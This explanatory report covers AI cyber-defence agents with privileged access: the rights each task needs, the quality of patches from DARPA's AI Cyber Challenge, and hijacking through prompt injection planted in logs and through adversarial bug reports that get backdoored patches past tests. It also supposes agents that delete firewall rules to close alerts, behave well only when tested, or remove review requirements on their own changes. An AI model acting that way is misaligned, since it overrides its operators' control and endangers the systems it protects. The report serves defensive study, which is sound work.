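# Autonomous cyber-defence agents with privileged access: how they could be hijacked or misaligned, and how much damage could follow

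## What defensive agents do and what access they need

A defensive agent is an AI system that chooses and takes steps to protect computers, such as searching code for flaws, repairing them, or cutting an infected machine off from its network. Automated defence is older than today's AI. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which programs called cyber reasoning systems found and patched flaws without human help while attacking the same flaws in their rivals' systems. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, point out that those programs could handle only the file formats and classes of flaw the contest had fixed in advance. Large language models (LLMs) removed much of that restriction because they can read unfamiliar code, run other programs as tools, and choose their next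 step from the results. Most current defensive agents consist of an LLM, some tools, and the permissions it has when using them.

The damage an agent could do depends most on its permissions. An ordinary user account lets its owner open some files and run some programs. Privileged access adds further rights, such as installing software, changing other people's accounts or altering firewall rules. Write access is permission to change a system rather than only read from it. Some defensive work needs neither, but some needs both, however well the agent is engineered. To contain an intruder on a machine, for example, a program must be able to disconnect that machine.

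### Scanning, patching, responding

An agent that scans code needs only read access to the repository, where programmers keep a program's source code and the history of its changes. The agent reads the code and writes a threat model, which describes who might attack the program and how. It then follows data inward from the points where outsiders can supply it, and flags places where that data could do something the programmers never meant to allow. The AI company Anthropic describes roughly this sequence for its own scanner in *Use Claude Security*. The scanner covers up to eight repositories in one project and scans again when programmers add changes.

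To confirm a flaw, the agent needs more access. It must be able to execute commands somewhere, because it has to run the program and find a proof of vulnerability, an input that makes the program fail in a way that shows the flaw is real. In *The defender's window is closing*, OpenAI puts this work in isolated, short-lived environments and keeps policies and secrets (passwords, keys) in a separate control layer.

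Scanning a network requires finding out what is on it, since many large organisations have no complete list of the machines they own. In a playbook for customers, OpenAI has agents reconcile cloud records, deployment settings and lists of who owns which service, then link each exposed entry point to the code behind it. This also requires only read access, but the resulting map of the organisation would be valuable to an intruder, so even read-only access carries risk.

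Patching has two halves that people tend to run together. Writing the patch happens on a copy. In the version of Claude Security that runs inside Claude Code, its programming agent, Anthropic has one agent draft the change in a scratch copy of the repository and another run the project's tests, where it has any, and read the altered lines. If the reviewing agent can't vouch that the change fixes the flaw, adds no new one and otherwise leaves the program's behaviour alone, the user gets a short explanation instead of a patch. (How often such patches are wrong anyway is a question on which DARPA's later contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, supplies the best evidence.)

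Installing the patch means replacing the software on every machine that runs it, which requires administrator rights on those machines. Large organisations do this through the management plane, the central tools they use to configure and update all their machines. An agent that installs patches across a large organisation therefore needs access to the management plane, while an agent that only writes them does not.

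To respond to an intrusion, an agent also starts by reading alerts, sign-in records and lists of running programs. If it judges that someone has broken in, it can stop a program, lock an account, block an address or take a machine off the network. Dotterrer and colleagues note that most current approaches train agents by trial and error in simulated networks. Such agents choose containment steps and firewall changes quickly, but struggle when the decision depends on context or the network is unfamiliar. For example, a hospital's medication server and a spare laptop may set off the same alert but need different responses. An agent without write access can advise a human responder but can't contain the intrusion.

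| Task | What the agent reads | What it can change | Rights the task takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing code | Source code, change history | Nothing; it returns a report | Read access to the repository |
| Confirming a flaw | The same, plus the running program's output | Files in a test environment | Permission to run commands there |
| Mapping a network | Cloud records, configurations, replies from live machines | Nothing on purpose, though a probe can upset fragile equipment | Read access across cloud accounts, often with log-in credentials |
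| Drafting a patch | Source code, tests | A copy of the code | Permission to submit a proposed change |
| Merging a patch | The same, plus reviewers' comments | The main version of the program | Write access to the repository |
| Installing software | Lists of machines and versions | Programs on every centrally managed machine | Administrator rights through the deployment system |
| Containing a machine (endpoint protection) | Running processes, files, security logs | Processes, files, the machine's network connection | Administrator-level rights on each machine |
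| Containing an account (identity system) | Sign-in records, group memberships | Passwords, open sessions, other people's rights | Administrator rights over the user directory |
| Containing traffic (firewall) | Traffic logs, current rules | Which connections the network allows | Configuration rights on the firewall |

These tasks require the same rights whether a person, a script or an AI system does them, though products differ in the details. The potential damage increases very unevenly from one row to the next. Security engineers call the set of systems that one failure or compromise can damage its blast radius. This may be just the container for a code reviewer in a sealed container, but it is every machine on the deployment list for an agent with deployment rights.

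### Why defenders want automation

Speed is the main argument for automating response. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an intrusion campaign in which its model Claude directed the attack tools with near independence. Dotterrer and colleagues call it the first documented autonomous cyber attack. That slightly overstates its autonomy, since they also report some human intervention and failings in the model's reasoning, but the attackers still compromised several networks at once. They say defenders must now react to attacks that advance as fast as a model generates text. If a person has to approve every countermeasure, the defence has to wait for whoever is on call.

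The main argument for using agents to patch software is the backlog of unpatched flaws. Under its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gives selected organisations its strongest models for defensive work and also scans open-source software itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May, says the company had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of patches for 75. That count was early, since most of the customary 90 days before publication remained, and some maintainers patch without announcing it. Even so, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, another 827 confirmed ones were waiting for Anthropic to report them, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. CyberScoop cites a joint report by the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, which concluded that organisations are "likely to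 be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects that AI companies have talked up the offensive threat and then offered AI defence as the solution. The companies do have a commercial interest, but the backlog is also real, and the maintainers who asked for fewer reports were not selling a product.

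Too few people are available to check, approve and install fixes. An agent that writes patches faster may lengthen the queue of fixes waiting for them unless checking also gets faster. This creates a constant temptation to let the agent approve its own work.

### Proposing a change and carrying it out

An agent proposes a change when a person must accept it before it takes effect, and carries out a change when its own action is the last step. In open-source software, proposals are usually pull requests, which are sets of edits that a project's maintainers can accept, amend or refuse.

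In Patch the Planet, for example, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits use OpenAI's models to find and fix flaws in open-source projects. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the work produced 64 pull requests and 51 filed issues across 19 projects in the first week. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), security engineers review the findings before passing them to the maintainers, who decide how to act on them. Submitting a pull request requires no control over the project, because most public projects let anyone submit one.

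At least on paper, the two companies' own scanning products also propose changes rather than making them on their own. Anthropic promises on its *Claude Security* product page that a human will review and approve every patch. OpenAI says in *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* that an engineer decides whether to apply a change.

Those assurances cover the patch but not what the agent does while preparing it. Anthropic never applies the Claude Code version's patches automatically, but it recommends running that version in auto mode, in which agents proceed without asking permission at each step. OpenAI warns that local scans with its command-line tool run with the user's own operating-system permissions and don't pause for approval, and it tells users to remove unrelated credentials first. An engineer's laptop often holds keys to live systems, and an agent that is officially there only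 to suggest patches may be able to do most of what the engineer could do on that laptop.

Codex, OpenAI's general programming agent, can run with tighter settings. OpenAI says that in read-only mode it can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. When Codex runs on a user's own machine, OpenAI by default gives it no network access and lets it write only inside the active workspace. Two tools from one company can therefore have quite different access, and a buyer can't tell how much access a tool has from the words "for human review" on a product page.

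The review step is a setting that somebody can change. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, enforces review through branch protection, a set of rules that can block a change until a person approves it. The vendor OX Security asks for administration rights over its customers' repositories, partly so that they can fix weak branch protection with one click, for example by requiring reviews. The same rights normally also allow the review requirement to be removed. The feature is sensible, and "one click" suggests that a person makes the change, but an AI agent with the same rights could remove the review requirement for its own proposed changes.

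The volume of proposed changes also strains human review. At Ramp, a financial technology company that OpenAI presents as a case study, agents found, validated and patched about 100 issues in six days while humans reviewed the pull requests. That is about 17 a day on top of the staff's other work. If a tired reviewer approves everything, an agent that is only permitted to propose changes is in effect executing them.

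Limiting an agent to proposing actions does the most harm during incident response. If a recommendation to isolate a machine waits forty minutes for approval, the intruder may already have moved on to another machine. Arguments for a faster response therefore largely support letting the agent act without waiting for approval.

### Who deploys such agents in late 2026

In company announcements, "access" nearly always means a customer's access to a model. The announcements contain much less about the model's access to the customer's machines.

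Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven named partners, including Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and extended access to over 40 more organisations (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It added about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic expected partners to use the model to search their own code for flaws, test finished programs without the source code, secure endpoints such as laptops and servers, and run penetration tests, which are attacks on a system with its owner's consent. Read access is enough for searching code, but securing endpoints could mean anything from giving advice to having full control of the devices. The launch page lists the model's price but not the rights it holds inside a partner's network. On 6 October Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move into the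 "Specialized Access" tier of its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the model's blocks on security work for vetted professionals but does not specify which systems the model can access.

Claude Security, formerly Claude Code Security, has fuller documentation. For code on GitHub, an owner installs Anthropic's app and chooses which repositories it can access. For other hosts, the customer supplies the repository's address and an access token. A user who clicks "Fix" on a finding opens a Claude Code session to write the repair. Anthropic's help page doesn't list the permissions the GitHub app requests, so customers can't tell from it whether the app can write to repositories as well as read them.

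OpenAI groups its defensive work, including Patch the Planet, under the name Daybreak. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), people decide which findings to investigate and which changes to apply. One branch, the Daybreak Defense Factory, runs scanning and patching remotely, and OpenAI says a customer's team can review the fixes. OpenAI states the firmest limits for the cloud version of Codex. It runs the agent in an isolated container, keeps it offline by default after setup, and removes stored secrets before the agent starts work. Open-source projects in Patch the Planet also receive credits for automating maintenance and release workflows. An agent in a release workflow works close to the step that sends software to users, but the announcement doesn't specify that agent's permissions. OpenAI is also extending the programme to sensitive organisations, and has committed $1 billion in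 subsidised access over six months for a group that includes local governments, community banks and critical infrastructure operators.

Security operations products are the most likely to have write access to live systems, because security staff use them to watch a network and shut intruders out. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced work with partners to build its Mythos 5 model into products for security operations and incident response. The customer's staff never prompt the model directly; they receive a defined output, such as a list of suggested patches. OpenAI has a similar scheme, whose announced partners include CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, which sell endpoint protection; Okta, which sells identity systems; and Fortinet and Check Point, which sell firewalls. These companies' conventional products already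 hold rights from the bottom rows of the table. Neither AI company makes clear in its announcement whether the model can use those rights or only write advice for someone who can. That depends on the product and would need to be checked in the vendors' manuals.

The US government is also promoting AI-enabled defensive tools. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 30 days to issue directives, through the cybersecurity agency CISA, that expand federal programmes for these tools and ease access to them for federal agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". It gave the Treasury the same 30 days to form a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from industry, to coordinate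 scanning for flaws and to prioritise and distribute patches.

The order has no provision on what rights these tools may hold on a hospital's network, or on whether a person must approve what they install. The AI Now Institute criticises the order for this kind of haste. Permissions belong in the directives more than in a presidential order, but rural hospitals are among the places least likely to have a specialist who can set them well.

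### Three ways to fail

An ordinary program usually keeps its instructions apart from the data it processes, but an LLM takes in both as text. The model can therefore misread untrusted content as a command, a fault that *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls "instruction boundary collapse". Attackers exploit this fault through prompt injection, in which they hijack an AI system by placing instructions in text or data that it reads. Defensive agents are badly exposed because their job is to read hostile material, including strangers' code, malware, and logs that contain whatever an intruder typed.

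Security engineers knew of a similar problem, called the confused deputy, long before LLMs. Someone who lacks certain rights tricks a program that has them into using them. The programmer Norm Hardy described the classic case in 1988. A compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) had permission to write in a system directory, which also held the billing records. A user who had no right to access those records gave their file name as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote them without a stolen password or a failed permission check.

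Like the compiler, a defensive agent that reads a poisoned file can be tricked into misusing its access, but its rights may be far wider and almost any sentence might work as a request. The AI Now Institute argues that the access an agent needs to find or patch flaws can give attackers a way into the machine that hosts it. Its researchers achieved remote code execution, the ability to run commands of their choice on someone else's machine, just by having a coding agent review a doctored library. The standard remedy is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task requires. This works well for a code reviewer, but less well for an agent whose task is to contain an intruder anywhere on a network.

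A defensive agent can fail its operator through honest error, hijacking or misalignment. Suppose an agent with the right to change a manufacturer's firewalls deletes the rule that separates the office network from the operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. If this was honest error, the agent was trying to do the job its operator set but made a mistake, perhaps because it took the rule to be obsolete. Hijacking means that an outsider or insider gained control of what the agent does, by planting an instruction in a log file (prompt injection), stealing the agent's credentials, or tampering with an update that the company trusted (a supply-chain attack). Misalignment means that the AI system was pursuing something its operator did not intend, without anyone having hijacked it. For example, training might have rewarded the agent for closing alerts, and it deleted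 the rule because the rule produced many of them.

Whether the agent made a mistake, was hijacked or is misaligned, the firewall's log holds the same entry and the damage on the factory floor is the same, but the precautions differ. Tests on a realistic network should expose many mistakes, because they can occur as easily in a test as in service. An attacker, however, can wait until the tests are over before hijacking the agent. A misaligned agent capable enough to recognise a test might behave well during it, in which case neither a clean test record nor secure passwords would reveal the fault.

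## How automatic patching works and how often the patches are wrong

Researchers have measured defensive agents' accidental errors most carefully in patch writing. Most of the evidence comes from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, and from later manual reviews of patches for flaws from the challenge.

### The two DARPA contests

The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge was the more artificial contest. Its entrants worked on binaries (the machine code a computer runs) in an operating system built for the contest. Leading entrants such as Mayhem and Mechanical Phish relied mainly on fuzzing and symbolic execution, according to *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026). A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs until one makes it crash. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and works out which values would make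 the program reach a given instruction.

In that contest, a service earned fewer points if its patched version ran slower, used more memory or lost a function, and it went offline for a round while its team installed the new version. A team could therefore lose more points by fixing a flaw that nobody was attacking than by leaving it alone. Operators of real services face a similar choice whenever they schedule an update.

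*ATLANTIS* (2025), the technical report by the winning team, Team Atlanta, notes that the AI Cyber Challenge moved to real open-source software, of the kind that healthcare and energy systems depend on, and made LLMs central. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025. The fullest account is *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who had the systems' source code and the organisers' database. Many of them belong to Team Atlanta, and others to two rival teams or to Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest. They are not neutral, though much of what they report about patch quality is unflattering to everyone involved.

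The final lasted about 143 hours. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on Team Atlanta's patching component, explains that teams could no longer interact with their systems once they had installed them on the contest's cloud. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on LLMs. The organisers set 53 tasks, 48 of which counted, and planted 63 flaws in the projects used, which included curl, Wireshark and systemd. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on historical ones, so that an LLM couldn't simply recall a published fix. About half could be anywhere in a code base. The rest were in a recent change, which the system had to examine much as a reviewer examines a pull request.

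### From a suspected flaw to a submitted patch

A cyber reasoning system first looks for candidate flaws. All seven finalists ran fuzzers, and five also used LLMs and static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, to list suspicious places. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing by itself to find out how much the newer methods added. It exposed 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where an input often has to follow a strict format before it reaches the faulty code. The finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. Fifteen of those were in recent changes, where a model can read the altered lines and work out what input would trigger the flaw.

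The system then tries to produce a proof of vulnerability, an input that makes the program crash. Usually an LLM writes a short Python script that builds this input. Three teams divided the work between an agent that gets the program to reach the suspicious line and an agent that makes it fail there. The program runs under a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program when it does something forbidden, such as writing outside its own memory, and reports where this happened. The proof later serves as a test, since an input that crashed the old program must not crash the patched one. But a valid proof does not always work on the first run. One flaw in systemd appeared only on the second, so systems that tried the input once discarded a valid proof.

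The next step is to find the cause, which may be far from the crash. Suppose one function fails to clear a pointer (a stored memory address), and much later another function follows that pointer to memory the program has already released. The crash report names the second function, although the mistake is in the first. Four teams used a separate component for this analysis. Three of them compared several proofs of the same flaw, because what the crashes have in common narrows the search.

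A patching agent now takes the crash report, searches the code for whatever else it needs, and writes a diff, which lists the lines to delete and insert. The system applies the diff to a copy of the program, compiles it, reruns the proof and runs the project's own tests. If a check fails, the system sends the error message back to the agent, which tries again. One team skipped the project's tests. Others added checks, such as replaying more proofs, asking another LLM to judge the patch, or fuzzing the patched program for a few minutes.

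Most systems also removed duplicates before submitting, since one fix often deals with several proofs. A patch earned three to six points and a proof one or two, but the value halved over the course of a task, so earlier submissions earned more. The penalty for errors was mild. A system that got half its submissions on a task wrong lost 6% of its points for that task. This made sense in a contest meant to encourage experiment, but a maintainer who had to read the bad patches would probably want a larger penalty.

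### Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck

Team Atlanta, drawn from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, designed Atlantis to combine as many methods as possible. Atlantis had eight different patching agents, including SWE-agent, an existing open-source tool. It stopped as soon as any of them produced a patch that passed. It then replayed every proof it had, and an LLM also judged whether the patch dealt with the cause. Atlantis scored 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than the runner-up.

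Trail of Bits built Buttercup around a fixed workflow and used LLMs only where conventional tools fell short. The team avoided expensive reasoning models because it thought they were unnecessary if the problem was divided well. Separate agents looked for the cause, chose a strategy, wrote the patch and studied failures. Buttercup tested its patches against up to 15 variants of a proof. It came second with 219.4 points.

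Theori, a US and South Korean company, gave the models much more freedom. Its system, RoboDuck, kept a list of suspected bugs, and its agents tried to prove and patch each one. RoboDuck would also submit a patch for a flaw it had failed to prove, but only after waiting at least 45 minutes and only if its earlier patches had done well. It had more points than Buttercup before penalties for inaccuracy. The penalties reduced its score by 16.3 points, and it finished third, 8.7 points behind Buttercup.

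These designs explain less of the ranking than one might expect, because much of the winning margin came from continuing to run. A Wireshark task produced about a terabyte of compiled files, and the performance of both Buttercup and RoboDuck declined at around that stage, probably because they ran out of disk space. The central scheduler of another team's system, Lacrosse, ran out of memory and never recovered. The rules forbade anyone from intervening. An organisation that leaves a defensive agent unattended needs some separate way to notice that the agent has stopped.

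### What the headline figures count

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gave these results as 77% and 61% because DARPA then believed there were 70 planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives the corrected percentages, but it mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws "identified". The systems patched 80% of the flaws they found. A flaw counts as patched if any of the seven systems fixed it, so no single system did this well.

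The contestants also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA reported 18 of these in August 2025, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, 12 of them patched. They don't explain the difference, but the likely reason is further checking after the ceremony.

Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. This average excludes the time a maintainer would need to read the patch, test it and release a new version.

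DARPA's presentation defines the other widely quoted figure, $152 per task, as the cost of one success, which could be a patch but could also be a proof of a flaw, a verdict on a warning from a static analysis tool, or a "bundle" linking such findings. The teams spent $359,000 in all, which at $152 each implies about 2,360 successes. Yet Zhang and colleagues list only 590 submissions after removing duplicates, and those include wrong ones. DARPA's count therefore probably includes duplicates, since Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Dividing the total spending by the roughly 99 correct patches gives about $3,600 per patch, which may still be good value because it also covers finding and proving the flaws.

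### Patches that pass every check and are still wrong

To judge how hard the planted flaws were to fix, Zhang and colleagues gave all 63, with proofs, to two simpler agents. These were the August 2025 version of Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a small agent taken from Atlantis that searches the code and writes a patch. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 whose training data ended too early to include the final's flaws.

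Across 63 flaws, Claude Code produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check. The patches compiled, the input that demonstrated the flaw no longer crashed the program, and the project's tests passed. Two experts then read the patches and rejected 20 of them (37.7%). They also rejected 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 patches (45.6%). Claude Code had therefore fixed 33 of the flaws, and MultiRetrieval 31.

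Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in model fees, but checking them took a person a week. Generating patches cheaply therefore does little to relieve the shortage of reviewers.

The contest systems had more elaborate checks than these two agents, but the accuracy of their patches varied widely. Zhang and colleagues report the following accuracy for each team, excluding duplicate patches.

| Team | System | Patches counted | Correct |
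|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Atlantis | 37 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | Buttercup | 24 | 79.2% |
| Theori | RoboDuck | 63 | 31.7% |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | 60 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | Artiphishell | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | 4 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 3 | 33.3% |

Altogether, about 99 of the 202 patches were correct. The average is a little unfair because most of the bad patches from RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain came in bursts on one or two tasks, probably because the systems kept generating patches in parallel without filtering them. Artiphishell's perfect score is based on only 11 patches. It fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting, which probably helped, but Zhang and colleagues suspect it also happened to patch easier flaws.

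The table and the experts' review measure slightly different things. In the contest, the organisers tested each patch against proofs from all the teams, so a patch could fail because a rival had found another way to trigger the flaw. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless treat the 16% to 21% failure rates of Atlantis and Buttercup as comparable with the two simple agents' 38% to 46%. On that reading, better checking roughly halves the share of patches that are wrong.

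A flaw in Wireshark, a program that records and decodes network traffic, shows how a wrong patch can pass its checks. Each packet states its own length, which an attacker can set to any number, and Wireshark used that number to size a memory operation. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a 60-byte packet states a length of 5,000, so the program reads past the end of the packet and crashes. An agent given this packet as proof of the flaw adds a rule that rejects any stated length above 4,000. The program compiles, the proof no longer crashes it, and the tests pass because their packets state accurate lengths. But if the attacker changes the stated length to 3,000, the packet passes the new rule and the program still reads past the end. A correct patch would use the number of bytes that arrived. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that many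 agents still relied on the stated length.

In that study, Team Atlanta sorted 145 such patches, covering 34 of the planted flaws, by what was wrong with them. Some patches fall into more than one category.

| What went wrong | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The patch changed normal behaviour | 55 | A correct check, followed by an early exit that skips later work |
| It hid the symptom | 38 | A larger buffer where the size calculation was off by one |
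| The safeguard was too weak | 28 | A memory limit that still allows huge requests |
| It used the wrong function or type | 15 | Wireshark's stated packet length |
| It took the wrong security approach | 15 | Allowing some remote lookups in Log4j that should all be off |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | A reasonable but imperfect fix |

In the most common error, the patch removes the flaw but also changes what the software does, so it may leave no security hole. Zhang and colleagues describe a patch for a Java archive library that rewrote the links inside an archive when it should only have checked them, and another for an image library that got the colours wrong at the edges. Any test that covered those functions would have caught the change, but none existed. An update containing such a patch would change the software's behaviour on every machine that installed it.

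### Measurements from 2026

Team Atlanta repeated the exercise with newer tools, in their February 2026 versions. It tested ten set-ups, which combined four agent programs with five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and its members checked all 630 patches by hand. The best set-ups correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws, and about 20% of their patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. The weakest correctly fixed about 36, and about 40% of its patches that passed were wrong. Each set-up ran only once, whereas the 2025 results for Claude Code pooled three runs, so the comparison probably understates the progress.

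The team also tried having an LLM choose among patches from several agents. The LLM was given only the information that each candidate had passed the automatic tests. Its choices generally matched or beat those of the best single agent, and three candidates were about enough. This may work because a patch that adds needless checks looks clumsier beside one that fixes the cause.

*PatchBench* (September 2026) tested mid-2026 models on different tasks. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest. Its patches stopped the original proof in 97.2% of tasks, but it solved only 59.2% once the researchers also checked for remaining security holes and changed behaviour. Roughly four in ten of the patches that stopped the proof failed some other check. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 solved 56.8%. Among the contest systems, Atlantis solved 48.4%, Buttercup 42.7% and RoboDuck 29.6%. A general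 programming agent with a recent model now outperforms the specialised systems that led the field in 2025.

Team Atlanta found that the choice of model mattered more than the agent program around it. *PatchBench* only partly supports this. GPT-5.6 Sol did almost equally well in Codex and in an open-source agent called OpenHands, but Opus 4.8 scored 56.8% in Claude Code and only 47.9% in OpenHands.

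*Prism* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, with a system of several agent teams fixing 77 of 92 vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge, or 83.7%. For 21 of them, the crash report didn't include the correct location for the fix, which can lead an agent to patch the symptom instead of the cause. The system fixed 13 of these. The 83.7% isn't directly comparable with the rate from the final, which had a smaller set of 63 vulnerabilities. Any such rate also depends heavily on how strictly the patches are checked. On *PatchBench*, the same Codex patches could have scored 97% or 59%.

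### What the contest did not test

Each system in the final ran in an isolated environment and sent diffs to the organisers for scoring, without installing patches on working machines. The contest therefore tested how well the systems wrote patches, but provided almost no evidence of what they would do with administrator rights over a live network. An accuracy of 84% is useful if a maintainer reads every patch before accepting it, but an agent that installed its own patches at that accuracy would install a faulty one about one time in six.

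The final had no adversary either. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future contest could have systems attack each other's patches. In 2025, the closest thing to an adversarial test was a set of 13 warnings, five of them false, which the organisers sent in the format used by static analysis tools to see whether the systems could identify the false ones. BugBuster judged ten correctly and Artiphishell nine, while Atlantis accepted two of the false ones. However, nobody had written the false warnings to steer a patch.

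Deploying the contest systems elsewhere has been slow. DARPA and its partner agency for health research added $1.4 million in prizes to encourage it. To collect, a team must show that it has deployed its system in critical infrastructure projects, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). All seven teams published their code, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found that other people largely could not use the systems, because each depended on contest infrastructure that no longer exists. They built a framework that runs such systems on ordinary machines, moved Atlantis onto it, and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects, three of them serious. In April, Georgia Tech (2026) announced that the team was working with the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation to standardise the systems for general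 use, including in real projects, which, unlike the contest, accept bug reports from strangers.

### Bug reports written to produce a bad patch

If the usual checks miss so many accidental mistakes, they could also miss a weakness designed to get past them. Researchers have tested this on general repair agents, which start from a written bug report, but apparently not on the contest systems.

In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025), researchers gave 51 malicious reports to SWE-agent, the open-source tool that Atlantis also used. The agent wrote a patch for every one, and 46 of the patches had the harmful effect the attacker wanted. Thirteen of those only wasted computing power or reviewers' time, but the agent also undid earlier security fixes in 13 of 14 attempts to make it do so.

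A subtler attack keeps the genuine request. *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025) describes a method that starts from a real bug report, finds a point the program passes through when the bug occurs, and makes small, plausible changes to the error trace, the requirements and the sample code. The agent then fixes the real bug but adds a security hole next to it.

Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, built a harder version of this attack. In one case, they took a report of a real bug in astropy, a library for astronomers, and added a made-up error trace and a request for a "resolver" at the start of a function. The agent fixed the bug and wrote the resolver, which runs a command taken from an environment variable (a setting supplied from outside the program). The patched code passed the project's tests.

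The researchers wrote 750 such reports, based on 150 real repair tasks and five kinds of security weakness, and tested them on an agent running GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R in turn. On average, 51.7% of the reports led to a patch that passed the tests but included the weakness. The agent fixed the original bugs about as often as before, so the test results did not reveal the problem.

That rate is presumably higher than an attacker would get on a first attempt, because Trad and colleagues kept only reports that had already led a trial agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the weakness into a patch. But an attacker can also test reports this way before submitting them. Exploiting the weakness also requires control of the environment variable, which often means already having some access to the machine.

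They also gave the 206 reports that had fooled all three models to Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, and 85.4% of them fooled it too. They suggest that better models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions more faithfully. The sample can't establish this because it excludes every report that any of the first three models resisted.

Screening was of limited help. LLM judges that read the reports, with guidance on what to look for, were right 62.3% of the time. Static analysis of the finished patches was right 39.4% of the time, and LLM judges reading those patches were right 55.4% of the time. Judges given the report, the patch and the static analysis averaged 65.9%, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.8%. In a sample of 600 attacks that got through, the judge had most often mistaken the malicious part for an ordinary bug fix or feature. In 161 cases it had looked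 for an open statement of bad intent, which few attackers will include.

The contest systems might resist this attack better, because they have usually reproduced the flaws they patch and give an attacker less text to work with. However, their automatic checks also miss some kinds of weakness. Extra fuzzing might reveal a hook that runs commands, but weak hashing, a poor way of scrambling secrets such as passwords, doesn't cause crashes. It was also the most successful of the five weaknesses, getting into 64% of MiniMax's patches. In all these experiments, an outsider asked for the weakness. An agent that meant to weaken a patch for its own reasons would face the same checks, and it could read the project's tests first.

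## Hijacking through the text and data the agent reads

A doctored bug report can make an agent write a bad patch, but the patch does no harm until somebody merges it. If the agent can also run commands or change settings, planted text can do damage during the investigation itself. A security agent looks for hostile text as part of its work, while an office assistant encounters it only if somebody gets it into a mailbox or a search result.

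Attackers can easily put text into logs. A web server usually records the address a visitor requests, the name the visitor's browser gives itself, and any username that fails to log in, all of which the visitor chooses. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that a request that probes a website for a flaw can therefore also carry a message, which the defender's own logging system delivers to the AI analyst. The attacker needs no password or access to the internal network. The defender can't simply discard the attacker's text, because it is often the best evidence of the attack.

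### Why a model mixes up data and instructions

Programmers have already solved a problem that looks much like this one, called SQL injection after the language used for database commands. Many websites once built these commands by pasting in a visitor's text, so a visitor could type something that the database ran as a command. The fix is to send the database a command with gaps for the visitor's text, and to send the text separately. The database then treats the text as a value to look up, whatever it contains.

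*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models have no equivalent cure. A model receives the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of a log file as a single sequence of tokens (fragments of words), and predicts the next one. Developers can label the log as untrusted, and AI companies train their models to give the operator's instructions priority. Both measures make the model less likely to follow an instruction in the log, but neither guarantees that it won't, because the label is just more text in the sequence and training only changes how likely each response is.

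David C therefore thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, such as the compiler that overwrote the billing records, but he calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". This is a reasoned opinion about current models, and a future model could in principle handle the two kinds of input differently. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives his view some support. It reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack on agents' use of tools to misplaced trust in whoever was giving the instructions. Chu classified the papers alone, so another reader might have traced some of those attacks to other causes.

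### Friendly Fire: a security review that runs the attacker's program

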